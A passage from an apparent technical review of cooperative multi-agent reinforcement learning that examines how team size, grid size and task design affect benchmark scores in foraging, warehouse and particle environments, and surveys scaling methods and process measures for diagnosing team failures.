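$$\langle \hat g, \nabla J\rangle = 0.5^{N-1}\cdot 2R\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2a_i-1) > 0.$$

If any agent chooses 0, then $R = 0$, so the estimate is zero and no agent learns anything. If all the agents choose 1, the inner product is positive. The chance of a useful estimate is therefore $0.5^N$, the chance that all $N$ agents choose 1.

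| Agents | Chance of a useful estimate | Average number of plays needed to get one | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 0.03 |

The signal-to-noise ratio is the average estimate divided by its standard deviation, which equals $1/\sqrt{2^N-1}$. Both fall as agents are added, but the average falls faster.

Lowe and colleagues state the result for a slightly different game, in which the team is rewarded whenever all the actions are equal, but their proof uses the game above. The difference matters because if the team were also rewarded when every agent chose 0, the true gradient at 0.5 would be zero, and no estimate could have a positive inner product with it. The game as stated would be easier to learn, since rewards would come twice as often and each would push the team towards one of two equally good solutions.

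The result also assumes that each update uses a single play. Lowe and colleagues used batches of 1,024 episodes in their experiments. In this game, a batch of that size would contain at least one useful play 63% of the time with 10 agents, but only 0.1% with 20.

Another assumption is that the method doesn't subtract a baseline, such as a critic's estimate of the expected reward. With an exact baseline and ten agents, about 38% of plays would give a gradient estimate that points the right way, but about as many would give one that points the wrong way. Successful plays would be just as rare as without the baseline, and nearly all of these gradient estimates would be around a thousand times smaller than the one from a successful play.

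The difficulty is greatest at the start of training. Once each of ten agents chooses 1 with probability 0.9, they succeed together 35% of the time. Most tasks also offer some reward for partial success. Cooperative-only food in LBF is the closest match to this game, but it works with at most four agents.

### Joint actions and observations

The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. An LBF agent has six actions, so two agents have 36 joint actions, five have 7,776 and ten have about 60 million. The standard methods never list them all, but a critic that evaluates joint actions has to generalise from a tiny sample.

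Observations grow more slowly. In spread, each agent observes its own velocity and position (4 numbers), the positions of the $N$ landmarks ($2N$), the positions of the other agents ($2(N-1)$) and their messages ($2(N-1)$, all zero because these agents can't send any). That makes $6N$ numbers per agent, or 18 for three agents and 60 for ten.

Lowe and colleagues mention that the input to MADDPG's critic grows linearly with the number of agents, which is true if each observation has a fixed length. In spread, each observation also gets longer as agents are added, so a critic that receives every observation gets $6N^2$ numbers for $N$ agents, which is 54 for three agents, 600 for ten and 60,000 for a hundred. A lower score on a larger version of spread may therefore come from the size of the network's input, even if the agents are no worse at dividing up the landmarks.

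RWARE avoids most of this growth because a robot's observation stays at 71 numbers, however many robots there are. If the robots share a network, their identity code still grows by one number with each added robot.

### Extra agents can make a task easier

In ordinary LBF, an extra agent can collect food alone or help a partner that would otherwise have to wait. Papoudakis and colleagues tested teams of three and four agents on a 15x15 grid with five food items. Seven of the nine methods scored higher with four agents. For example, MAA2C rose from 0.87 to 0.95 and QMIX from 0.09 to 0.25. IPPO and MAPPO scored lower, but their results with four agents varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance.

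Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025) point out in *Oryx* that some StarCraft battles also tend to get easier as both sides grow. Published methods often score higher with ten units against eleven than with five against six. The enemy has one extra unit in both battles, but this is a smaller relative advantage in the larger one.

Adding agents to spread also adds landmarks by default, while the area stays the same size. In the results from Lowe and colleagues, MADDPG's distance score rose from 1.767 with three agents to 3.345 with six. These figures are probably totals over all the landmarks, because 1.767 would be an implausibly long average distance in an area this small. If so, the rise doesn't show a decline in performance, because the distance per landmark hardly changed (0.59 to 0.56).

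Collision counts need a similar adjustment because three agents form three pairs, while six form 15. Collisions per episode rose from 0.209 to 1.366, but collisions per pair rose by only about 30%. MADDPG's advantage over DDPG still shrank, from 44% fewer collisions with three agents to 14% fewer with six.

### Larger grids need more time

An agent can't cross a 15x15 grid from corner to corner in 25 steps. If a test enlarges the grid but keeps the 25-step limit, returns will fall even for a perfectly coordinated team, because the average distance between two random cells on an $n \times n$ grid is $2(n^2-1)/(3n)$, which grows with $n$.

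| Grid | Average distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8x8 | 5.3 | 14 |
| 15x15 | 10.0 | 28 |
| 30x30 | 20.0 | 58 |

With 25 steps on a 30x30 grid, an average trip to one item leaves only five steps for everything else.

Raising the step limit in proportion to the side of the grid, for example from 25 steps on 8x8 to 47 on 15x15, is about right for agents that already know where to go. Untrained agents wander randomly, so the time they need to reach a distant cell grows roughly with the square of the distance. No single limit keeps the task equally hard for trained and untrained agents, so it is worth running the test with both a fixed and a proportional limit.

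Longer episodes also mean fewer of them. Twenty million training steps make 800,000 episodes of 25 steps but only about 426,000 of 47.

### Steps per delivery in the warehouse

RWARE scores are easier to compare across team sizes as the number of steps each robot takes per delivery. In an episode of 500 steps, a team of $N$ robots that makes $G$ deliveries takes

$$\frac{500N}{G}$$

robot steps for each one. The table applies this to the best scores that Papoudakis and colleagues reported.

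| Method | Tiny map, 2 robots | Tiny map, 4 robots | Small map, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 47 | 40 | 74 |
| IPPO | 49 | 63 | 101 |
| MAA2C | 119 | 62 | 194 |
| IA2C | 122 | 76 | 306 |

On the tiny map, robots trained with MAPPO each worked faster in a team of four than in a team of two. Three other factors could each be hiding a slowdown from congestion. The default settings doubled the number of requests along with the number of robots. Four robots sharing a network also collect twice as much experience per time step as two. Finally, Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every method on the four-robot task.

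Results from the other methods show how much the time per delivery depends on learning. With IA2C, it fell from 122 steps with two robots to 76 with four. Extra traffic can't have caused this, so the two-robot team had probably learned less. IPPO got slower with four robots, as one would expect from congestion, but its four-robot score was so uncertain that the true time could be anywhere from 47 to 95 steps.

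MAPPO needed 1.8 times as many steps per delivery on the small map as on the tiny one. Longer trips could explain the whole difference, although requested shelves were also harder to find and the robots had more room to avoid each other.

### Separating robots from requests

Later results make it possible to separate the two effects. In *Performant, Memory Efficient and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024) tested MAPPO and IPPO on 15 warehouse tasks as baselines for a new method. Some tasks were "hard" versions, so two robots on the ordinary tiny map can be compared with four robots with the same number of requests.

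| Map | Robots | Requests | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 2 | 7.80 | 4.19 |
| Tiny | 4 | 2 | 15.71 | 6.53 |
| Tiny | 4 | 4 | 17.36 | 10.47 |
| Large | 4 | 4 | 1.16 | 1.42 |
| Large | 8 | 4 | 1.27 | 1.52 |
| Large | 8 | 8 | 5.84 | 3.18 |

On the tiny map, doubling the robots alone doubled MAPPO's deliveries, and doubling the requests as well added little. On the large map, doubling the robots alone made almost no difference, but doubling both led to five times as many deliveries. Someone who compared only the default tasks would have credited the whole increase to the larger team.

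(These scores are lower than those of Papoudakis and colleagues, partly because training lasted 20 million steps instead of 40 million. The software also appears to be the JAX version of the warehouse, where a collision ends the episode, so they can't be reliably converted into steps per delivery.)

In the same results, with the number of robots fixed at four, MAPPO's deliveries fell as the map grew, from 17.36 on the tiny map to 6.75 on the small, 4.27 on the medium and 1.16 on the large. The large map is 2.6 times as tall and 1.6 times as wide as the tiny one. If longer trips were the only cause, MAPPO should still have made well over a third as many deliveries on the large map as on the tiny one, but it made about 7% as many.

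Some of the remaining loss comes from longer searches, because requested shelves are seven times as rare on the large map and even well-trained robots would take much longer to find them. The rest probably comes from the robots learning less, because rewards are so rare.

### Changing one factor at a time

A good scaling test consists of several separate series, each with one main variable. The sizes below are examples.

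| Series | Vary | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| LBF grid | 8x8, 15x15, 30x30 | Three agents, food levels and food per cell |
| LBF team | 2, 4, 8 agents | Grid, number of items, and two agents needed for every item |
| RWARE team | 2, 4, 8 robots | Map and four requests |
| RWARE map | Tiny, small, medium | Four robots and one request for every eight shelves |
| Spread | 3, 6, 12 agents | Area per agent |

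Some of these need small changes to the code. Spread also needs one landmark per agent, so its scores should be reported per landmark and per pair of agents.

Even then, the settings can't all be equally hard. Keeping the same amount of food per cell means two items on an 8x8 grid and about seven on a 15x15 grid, so the agents have more work to do. A scripted team can help show whether a lower score comes from the map or the method. In LBF it could use the nearest-food policy, and in RWARE a central planner that knows where the requested shelves are. If both teams' scores fall by half on a larger map, the map is probably just slower to work in. If only the learned team's score falls sharply, the method has a problem with scale. A testbed called STAT was built for this kind of controlled scaling.

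Hyperparameters tuned for four agents may work poorly for 40, but retuning at every size takes a lot of compute. One compromise is to tune at the smallest and largest sizes and report how much tuning improves results at the largest.

### Sharing networks within groups

Training a separate network for every agent takes a lot of computation in a large team, but a single shared network has to learn every agent's job. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise called SePS, which sorts the agents into groups before training and gives each group one network.

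The sorting works as follows.

1. All the agents act at random for a while, and the software records what they observe, do and receive.
2. An encoder network turns each agent's identity number into a short code of five numbers.
3. A decoder network receives this code along with the agent's current observation and action, and predicts its next observation and reward. The code is the decoder's only information about which agent it is dealing with, so agents that work in the same way end up with similar codes.
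4. A standard clustering method groups agents with similar codes.

The largest test had 200 agents in a version of the particle environments. Each agent had a colour that it couldn't see and had to move to the landmark of that colour. There were four colours, so SePS needed four networks. Training a separate network for each agent was not feasible.

| Agents | Colours | SePS, total return | SePS, per agent | One network with identity numbers, per agent |
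|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | −189.93 | −12.7 | −19.6 |
| 30 | 5 | −373.92 | −12.5 | −31.6 |
| 200 | 4 | −2,522.61 | −12.6 | −20.4 |

With SePS, the return per agent is nearly the same at every team size. This is good evidence that the method can handle a large mixed team, but it also shows that the agents barely affect each other. Even with 200 agents, each one only has to learn a small navigation task of its own, and Christianos and colleagues call the task trivial for independent learners.

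The experiment does show a problem with sharing one network. In a related test with ten agents, the single network did badly with as few as three colours, even though it received each agent's identity number. Making the network larger as colours were added did not fix this. Christianos and colleagues conclude that the network was big enough but that what it learned for one agent interfered with what it learned for another.

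The warehouse is a better test of teamwork because robots can get in each other's way. Christianos and colleagues used a version with two kinds of robot, each rewarded only for delivering shelves of its own colour.

| Robots | Separate networks | One network with identity numbers | SePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.93 | 2.42 | 7.03 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 10.35 | 20.88 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 21.30 | 32.27 |

Robots with separate networks learned almost nothing in the larger teams. With 16 robots, each SePS network learned from the deliveries of eight robots, which makes a sparse reward much less of an obstacle. Doubling the team from eight to 16 robots raised SePS's deliveries by only 55%, so each robot delivered less on average. Crowding is one possible reason.

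SePS can separate only agents that differ before they have learned anything. If 16 identical robots would do best with half working the left side of the warehouse and half the right, the random data would contain no sign of that split, and SePS would put them all in one group.

### Treating the team as a sequence

Another approach is to have the agents choose their actions in order, with each one taking into account what the earlier ones chose. The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) does this with the same kind of network that language models use. It relies on a theorem about the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average:

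$$A(o, a_{1:N}) = \sum_{m=1}^{N} A_m(o, a_{1:m-1}, a_m).$$

The advantage of a joint action is the sum of each agent's advantage, given the choices of the agents before it. If every agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action has a positive advantage. Ten LBF agents can then consider six options each, 60 in total, instead of about 60 million combinations.

MAT's agents continue to share their observations and choices after training, so MAT solves a slightly different and easier problem than MAPPO and QMIX do. In spread, the second agent can avoid the landmark that the first one is heading for. A high score from MAT therefore shows that a centrally controlled team can coordinate, which is useful in a warehouse with a reliable network.

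MAT compares every agent with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the team size. A team of 32 needs about a thousand comparisons per step, and a team of 1,024 needs about a million. Researchers at InstaDeep have developed several methods that avoid this quadratic growth.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models*, Daniel, de Kock and colleagues (2024) introduced Multi-Agent Mamba. It replaces MAT's comparisons with Mamba, a network that reads the agents one after another and keeps a running summary of fixed size. They trained it with ten seeds on 21 tasks, and it matched or beat MAT on 18. On tiny-4ag it made 29.28 deliveries, compared with 28.31 for MAT and 25.45 for MAPPO.

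The Mamba-based method's time per step grew linearly with the number of agents, while MAT's grew roughly quadratically. But the largest team, in a StarCraft-style battle, had only 27 agents, and the LBF and RWARE teams had at most four. Daniel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test very large teams and that their version lacks some of the original Mamba's memory savings in training. The experiments show that the method is faster than MAT, but not that it coordinates large teams any better.

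**Sable.** The new method that Mahjoub and colleagues introduced also keeps a running summary, but extends it over time, so the agents can remember earlier parts of the episode. At each step $t$, the summary $h$ is updated by

$$h_t = \kappa h_{t-1} + K_t^{\top} V_t,$$

where $K_t$ and $V_t$ are computed from all the agents' current observations and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, makes older information fade. The summary resets at the end of each episode.

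Sable did best on 34 of 45 tasks. In the warehouse, most of its advantage seems to come from memory, because without it Sable did about as well as the original MAT on the two RWARE tasks that Mahjoub and colleagues tried. The count also makes Sable's lead over MAT look more certain than it is. On the LBF task 15x15-3p-5f, Sable scored 0.92 and MAT 0.77, but Daniel and colleagues had reported 0.955 for MAT with the same number of seeds and training steps.

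To test larger teams, Mahjoub and colleagues modified LBF so that each agent's observation stayed the same size, and trained teams of 32, 64 and 128 agents. LBF was too slow for larger teams, so they built a new environment, Neom, for up to 1,024 agents. With 1,024 agents, MAT needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor. Sable's memory use grew linearly with the number of agents and was comparable to IPPO's. With 512 agents, Sable ran up to 6.5 times as fast as MAT.

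Sable's scores were only slightly better than MAT's in these tests. One likely reason is that Sable saves computer memory with very large teams by processing one time step at a time, which loses much of the long memory of earlier steps that helped it in the warehouse. IPPO did well at first but got worse as training continued. Better settings might have prevented this decline, since Mahjoub and colleagues lacked the resources to tune any method on the large tasks and reused settings from smaller ones.

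Formanek and colleagues built Oryx by adapting Sable to learn from recorded episodes. They tested it with up to 50 agents in Connector, a grid world in which each agent has to reach its own target and leaves a trail that no agent can cross. They trained Oryx on episodes recorded during Sable's training and compared it with MAICQ, an older method for recorded data that uses value decomposition.

Oryx and MAICQ scored fairly close to each other with small teams. From about 23 agents onwards, Oryx nearly matched the score of the Sable agents that had produced the data, while MAICQ reached only about 25% of it. MAICQ improved between 23 and 30 agents, which Formanek and colleagues attribute to their having enlarged the grid slightly to fit the extra agents. The grid stayed the same between 30 and 50 agents, so those results are clearer evidence about crowding.

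The table shows how far each method has been tested.

| Method | Largest team | Largest LBF team | Largest RWARE team | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SePS | 200, coloured landmarks | 12 | 16 | 4 networks instead of 200 |
| Multi-Agent Mamba | 27, StarCraft-style battle | 4 | 4 | Time per step grows linearly |
| Sable | 1,024, Neom | 128 | 8 | Memory grows linearly |
| Oryx | 50, Connector | – | 6 | Based on Sable's network |

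### Coordination or efficient computation?

The largest teams provide little evidence of coordination. In Neom, each agent has to find the value that belongs at its position in a repeating pattern. It observes whether its current value is right and which values it has already tried. The reward depends on the total distance between the team's pattern and the correct one, so an agent's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do.

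With 1,024 agents, Sable got about 40% to 50% of them to the right value. The task is a difficult credit assignment problem, since each agent has to detect its own effect on the shared reward among those of 1,023 others. Mahjoub and colleagues describe it as a difficult coordination challenge because of the shared reward, but the agents never have to act together or stay out of each other's way.

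Connector is a more convincing test because a poor move by one agent can block its partners for the rest of the episode. Mahjoub and colleagues trained four methods on it and kept the number of agents at roughly 10% of the number of cells.

| Agents | Grid | Sable | MAPPO | IPPO | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5x5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 7x7 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 10x10 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
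| 23 | 15x15 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.26 | −0.11 |

Sable and IPPO perform almost the same with three agents but very differently with 23. Memory limits can't explain the gap, because all four methods could run with 23 agents. MAT's low scores also show that seeing the earlier agents' choices isn't enough to perform well. The test still isn't perfectly controlled, since observations grow with the team and longer trips produce longer histories.

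A small task can isolate coordination better than a large one. Formanek and colleagues also built a maze in which two agents must first choose different colours, then remember which goal goes with their colour and get past each other at a junction. Oryx, trained on recordings of successful episodes, scored 0.94 out of 1. It scored 0.63 without memory, and 0 when the agents could no longer take each other's choices into account. These comparisons show what the team needed to coordinate, which the 50-agent test doesn't do.

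The difficulty of the underlying task also matters. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a follow-up to *Oryx*, tested networks of different sizes. Larger networks scored higher up to a point, but the improvement stopped at much smaller sizes in LBF and Connector than in RWARE. The paper describes LBF and Connector as considerably easier than RWARE. None of the methods above has been tested with more than 16 robots in RWARE.

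Before training a large team, a researcher can check how much the agents affect each other by running the task with one agent and the same amount of work per agent. If a hundred agents score about a hundred times as much as one, the task mainly tests whether the software can handle that many agents. If they score much less, they are probably getting in each other's way, and a method that makes up the difference has learned to coordinate them.

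## Finding out why a team failed

Suppose each of three four-robot teams makes two deliveries in a 500-step warehouse episode. All three teams have a return of 2, but a log of each team's 2,000 actions could show very different behaviour.

| Behaviour | Attempts to drive forward | Blocked attempts | "Do nothing" actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck in an aisle | 1,500 | 1,200 | 50 |
| Standing still | 100 | 2 | 1,700 |
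| Driving freely, but rarely fetching a requested shelf | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

The return counts only deliveries, so a researcher can't use it to tell whether robots are blocking each other or idle. The two problems need different remedies. Robots stuck in an aisle have to learn to give way, but that wouldn't help robots that rarely pick up the right shelf.

### Measuring how a team works

*Coordination Matters* proposes process-aware evaluation, which records how a team works as well as what it achieves. The paper sorts the measures into four groups and chooses different ones for LBF, RWARE and STAT, a simpler testbed in which agents divide tasks on a map among themselves.

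| Group | STAT | LBF | RWARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference and redundancy | Conflicts over tasks | Failed loads, synchronisation failures | Cancelled moves |
| Coordinated task completion | Tasks finished per step | Food collected, in total and per step | Deliveries, in total and per step |
| Participation and division of labour | Number of different tasks taken | Balance between agents, variety of partners | Unevenness of deliveries between robots |
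| Coordination efficiency | Forced idleness | Delay before a joint load | Steps per delivery, inactivity |

In LBF, a load event is one food item on one step when at least one agent beside it tries to load. Two agents loading the same item together count as one event. The failed-load rate is

$$\frac{\text{load events in which the loading agents' levels are too low}}{\text{all load events}}.$$

A failed load is also a synchronisation failure if the agents beside the item could have lifted it together but too few of them tried. This happens, for example, when a level-1 and a level-2 agent both stand beside a level-3 item and only one tries to load it. If the level-2 agent tries while its partner is still on the way, that is only a failed load.

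Participation balance measures how evenly the agents share successful loads. If agent $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all participation in them, the balance among $N$ agents is

$$\frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log N}.$$

The measure of how evenly agents take part is 1 when they all contribute equally and 0 when one agent does everything. If two of three agents split the work equally and the third never helps, it is 0.63.

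The main RWARE measures for $N$ robots and $H$ steps are

$$\text{cancelled-move rate} = \frac{\text{blocked forward moves}}{\text{attempted forward moves}}, \qquad \text{inactivity} = \frac{\text{"do nothing" actions}}{NH}.$$

Researchers have to choose these measures by judgement, and a poor choice can miss the problem. None of the RWARE measures records how often robots lift unrequested shelves, so they would show that the third team above delivers little but not why.

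### Conflicts over tasks in STAT

A STAT agent picks a task, travels to it, works on it for a fixed time and then picks another. It can't switch tasks on the way, and there are no collisions, so the agents' main coordination problem is to choose different tasks. If several agents pick the same task on the same step, the nearest one gets it and the others lose that step.

If $n_t(j)$ agents pick task $j$ at step $t$, the numbers of conflicts and idle agents are

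$$K_t = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[n_t(j) > 1], \qquad F_t = \sum_j \max(n_t(j) - 1,\ 0).$$

If four agents pick the same task, there is one conflict and three agents are left idle. If they split into two pairs and each pair picks a different task, there are two conflicts but only two idle agents. With nine agents, IQL and MAPPO had almost the same number of conflicts per decision step (0.173 and 0.181), but IQL left 0.615 agents idle and MAPPO 0.241. A typical IQL conflict therefore involved four or five agents, and a typical MAPPO conflict two or three.

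*Coordination Matters* made 276 comparisons, covering every pair of methods in each of nine STAT configurations. In 121 of them, the two methods' average returns were within 1% of each other. Of those pairs, 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts, 38 differed at least twofold in forced idleness, and nine differed at least fivefold in conflicts or forced idleness.

MAPPO and IPPO have identical results on every measure in seven of the nine configurations, so seven of the 121 similar pairs are uninformative. STAT agents see everything, so a centralised critic may have nothing to add. Leaving those pairs out barely changes the finding, since 31 of the remaining 114 still differ at least twofold in conflicts.

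A more serious objection is that the conflicts may not matter much. With five agents and 100 tasks, MAA2C and IQL had similar returns (6,090 and 6,106), even though IQL left nine times as many agents idle per decision step. At least one agent gets a task at every decision step, so an episode has at most 100 decision steps. At 0.154 idle agents per decision step, IQL loses at most about 15 agent-steps per episode. This is less than 1% of the roughly 2,500 agent-steps in the episode, which is too little to show in the return.

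An experiment with the reward supports this reading. The researchers retrained three methods with a penalty of 1 for each agent that lost a conflict. Conflicts fell by 22% for FDQN (a centralised form of Q-learning), 12% for QMIX and 4% for IQL, but the return, measured without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4%. Conflicts would matter more in a task where each one caused a crash or a long delay.

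### What more space, tasks and agents change

STAT also lets researchers change the map, the number of tasks or the number of agents separately. The table gives QMIX's results, starting from five agents and 25 tasks on a 25x15 map.

| Change | Return | Tasks finished per step | Conflicts per decision step | Idle agents per decision step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map enlarged to 50x30 | 1,262 → 856 | 0.314 → 0.174 | 0.137 → 0.108 | 0.197 → 0.178 |
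| Then tasks raised to 100 | 856 → 5,934 | 0.174 → 0.203 | 0.108 → 0.069 | 0.178 → 0.102 |
| Or agents raised to nine | 856 → 900 | 0.174 → 0.262 | 0.108 → 0.173 | 0.178 → 0.365 |

More space slowed the team down without causing more conflicts, which suggests that longer trips were the cause. More tasks raised the return, mainly because there was more to earn. There were fewer conflicts per decision, but *Coordination Matters* reports that the total generally rose because the agents made more decisions.

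Adding agents increased conflicts and doubled the number of idle agents. The team grew by 80%, from five agents to nine, but finished tasks only 51% faster. A likely reason is that nine agents soon run out of tasks when there are only 25, and some then wait while others finish. Conflicts are a less likely reason because, by the same calculation as before, they took up about 1% of the agents' time.

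The same reasoning can help in RWARE. If deliveries fall on a larger map while the cancelled-move rate stays the same, traffic is an unlikely cause. If the rate rises when the researcher adds robots, traffic is a more likely cause, but the researcher still has to check how much time the robots lose to cancelled moves.

### Failed loads and blocked robots

In the cooperative-only LBF task with two agents and full sight, MAPPO and IQL had nearly equal returns (0.984 and 0.994), but IQL's failed-load rate was 65% lower.

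| | MAPPO | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Failed-load rate | 0.532 | 0.188 |
| Synchronisation-failure rate | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| Delay before a joint load, in steps | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Food collected per step | 0.167 | 0.194 |

Only about 6% of MAPPO's failed loads were synchronisation failures. In the rest, an agent tried to load before its partner had arrived. Standard LBF doesn't penalise this, so most of these failures were probably harmless.

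IQL collected food 16% faster, clearing the grid in roughly 10 steps instead of 12. The shorter delay before loading accounts for only about a third of a step over two items. Most of the time saved must therefore come from earlier in the episode, perhaps because IQL's agents took more direct routes or agreed sooner on which item to collect first.

A single measure can be misleading. In the small-4ag warehouse, for example, the MAPPO team had far fewer blocked moves than the IPPO team but made almost no deliveries. The ± values are 95% confidence intervals.

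| | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per episode | 0.12 ± 0.31 | 2.71 ± 1.89 |
| Cancelled-move rate | 0.0016 ± 0.0012 | 0.0227 ± 0.0225 |
| Inactivity | 0.19 ± 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Steps per delivery, as logged | 42 | 132 |

The last row understates MAPPO's steps per delivery because the software records 0 for an episode with no deliveries. This pulls the average down and makes MAPPO look three times as efficient as IPPO. Dividing 500 steps by 0.12 deliveries gives about 4,200 steps per delivery for MAPPO, compared with 185 for IPPO.

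LBF has a similar problem. With three agents and full sight, QMIX had the lowest failed-load rate and the shortest loading delay of four methods, but its return was only 0.03. The delay covers only food the team collected, and QMIX collected very little. Process measures are therefore safe to compare only alongside how much work each team completed.

### How much each agent contributes

A team can also fail because one agent does all the work. When the agents share a common reward, the return doesn't show this. In *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) measure each agent's contribution as the reward the team would have lost if that agent had done nothing.

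At each step of a test, the software makes one copy of the environment for every agent. The real environment runs the chosen actions and gives the team reward $r^t$. In agent $i$'s copy, that agent does nothing while the others act as chosen, which gives $r^t_{-i}$. The agent's importance is the average difference over all $T$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^t - r^t_{-i}\right).$$

This substitute for the Shapley value takes less computation. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every possible subset of its teammates. The two measures can differ on a single step. The table uses the earlier LBF example, with agents of levels 1 and 2, a large item worth 0.75 and a small one worth 0.25.

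| What happens on the step | Difference in team reward, for each agent | Shapley value, for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both load the large item | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Both load the small item | 0 | 0.125 |

Both agents get full credit for the large item, because neither could have lifted it alone, and no credit for the small item, because if one hadn't collected it, the other would have. Importance therefore measures how much the team needed an agent at that moment, and the agents' values need not add up to the team's reward.

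Mahjoub and colleagues found that the two measures agree closely, with average correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 in teams of two to four agents. Importance also correlated strongly with the agents' individual rewards, which the agents never saw in training. In a version of LBF with fixed levels of 1, 2 and 3, importance ranked the agents in the right order.

Importance is also much faster to compute than the Shapley value. With 20 agents, it took 0.17 seconds per step, while the Shapley value took more than two hours because 20 agents form about a million subsets. A normal step took 0.009 seconds, so computing importance still makes testing about 19 times slower.

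On the LBF task 15x15-3p-5f, MAA2C's agents were more equally important than MAPPO's, which Mahjoub and colleagues suggest is a reason MAA2C scored higher. LBF levels are random in every episode, so a good team should need all its agents about equally in the long run. Mahjoub and colleagues also found that agents contributed more evenly on 10x10-3p-3f when they shared a network. With separate networks, a few agents dominated, especially with IQL and VDN.

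Each of these comparisons comes from a single training run. Uneven importance could result from poor learning as easily as cause it, because an agent that has not learned to collect food will have low importance, whatever kept it from learning.

In RWARE, importance was less reliable for teams that made some deliveries. For these teams, both importance and the Shapley value agreed less often with the ranking by individual rewards, which Mahjoub and colleagues attribute to the many steps with no reward. Importance is also calculated only one step ahead, so a robot that backs out of an aisle to let another through gets no credit for a delivery ten steps later. A motionless robot can also still block an aisle, so doing nothing is not equivalent to being absent.

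### Clues from training and from starting positions

Training logs can show whether a team has stopped exploring. *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tracks the entropy of each agent's policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$, and how much the policy changes between updates. Entropy is high when the agent chooses almost at random and zero when it always makes the same choice. In one run on the foraging task 15x15-3p-5f, these measures suggested that MAPPO had settled early on a mediocre policy while MAA2C kept improving.

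Khlifi and colleagues also counted how often trained RWARE robots used each action. MAPPO and MAA2C seemed to rely heavily on doing nothing, and they suggest that Q-learning methods fail partly because they don't learn to use that action. The evidence for this is weak because their formula applies a softmax to the raw counts, which can make a slight preference look like near-total reliance. If a robot does nothing 110 times and drives forward 100 times, doing nothing gets a weight about 22,000 times as large. In *Coordination Matters*, the IPPO robots on tiny-4ag almost never used that action and still delivered shelves, so robots can manage without it.

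Other teams fail only from certain starting positions. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for these positions in MPE by comparing the agents' Q-values before an episode begins. Agents with a common reward should estimate similar returns, so a large gap between their highest Q-values may be a sign that the team will fail. The paper counts an episode as a failure if its return is in the worst 5% for random starts. In speaker-listener, with a separate network for each agent, 11% of episodes with a large gap failed, compared with 5% of random ones. In spread, with three agents sharing one network, choosing starts with a large gap found fewer failures than choosing at random.

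A gap between the agents' estimates does not necessarily mean that they disagree about how to coordinate. The speaker sees only the target's colour, so only the listener's estimate can reflect how far away the landmarks are. The method may just be finding episodes in which the listener has a long way to go. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a low reward alone cannot show whether poor coordination or one agent's own weakness caused the failure. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the first agent to look unstable is not always the source of the problem.

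Most of this evidence is correlational, and a detectable behaviour may not affect the return. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested 37 tasks from MPE and other benchmarks. Agents' actions depended on past observations in all 37, but giving agents memory reliably raised the return in only 16. To measure that effect, the researchers had to train teams with and without memory.

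### A worked diagnosis

The process measures above help narrow down why the MAPPO team on small-4ag delivered so little.

Only about one in 600 attempts to drive forward failed. If robots had been stuck face to face and still pushing, nearly every attempt would have failed, so that kind of traffic jam is unlikely.

Inactivity averaged 19% across five runs, but nearly all of it came from one run, as the confidence interval shows. For five values that can't be negative, the 95% interval can extend at most 2.78 times the average on either side, and it reaches that limit only when one value accounts for the whole total. Here the limit is 0.527 and the reported half-width is 0.525, so one run must have been idle about 95% of the time and the other four almost never.

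So there are probably two problems. The testing rule may be the cause of the idle run, because it always takes each robot's most likely action. A robot that does nothing with probability 0.3 and takes each of the other four actions with probability 0.175 would be active 70% of the time if it sampled its actions, but it may never move under this rule.

In the other four runs, the robots are busy but rarely deliver. They could be turning in circles, lifting and dropping the same shelf, or carrying shelves that nobody requested. We can't tell which from the published measures.

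The replay with sampled actions could help explain why a team failed, as well as why the published scores conflict. During the replay, the researcher should count turns, forward moves, total lifts and lifts of requested shelves, and record each policy's entropy. With five actions, the maximum entropy is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

| Result of the replay | Likely cause | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
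| Many deliveries with sampled actions | The testing rule traps robots that have learned the job | Repeat the comparison from new starting positions |
| Few deliveries, entropy near 1.61 | The robots found too few rewards to learn from | Retrain with twice as many requests |
| Few deliveries, entropy near 0 | The robots settled on a poor policy too early | Retrain with a larger bonus for varied actions |
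| Robots lift requested shelves but rarely reach a goal | Credit for a delivery doesn't reach the earlier steps | Retrain with ten-step returns instead of five-step ones |

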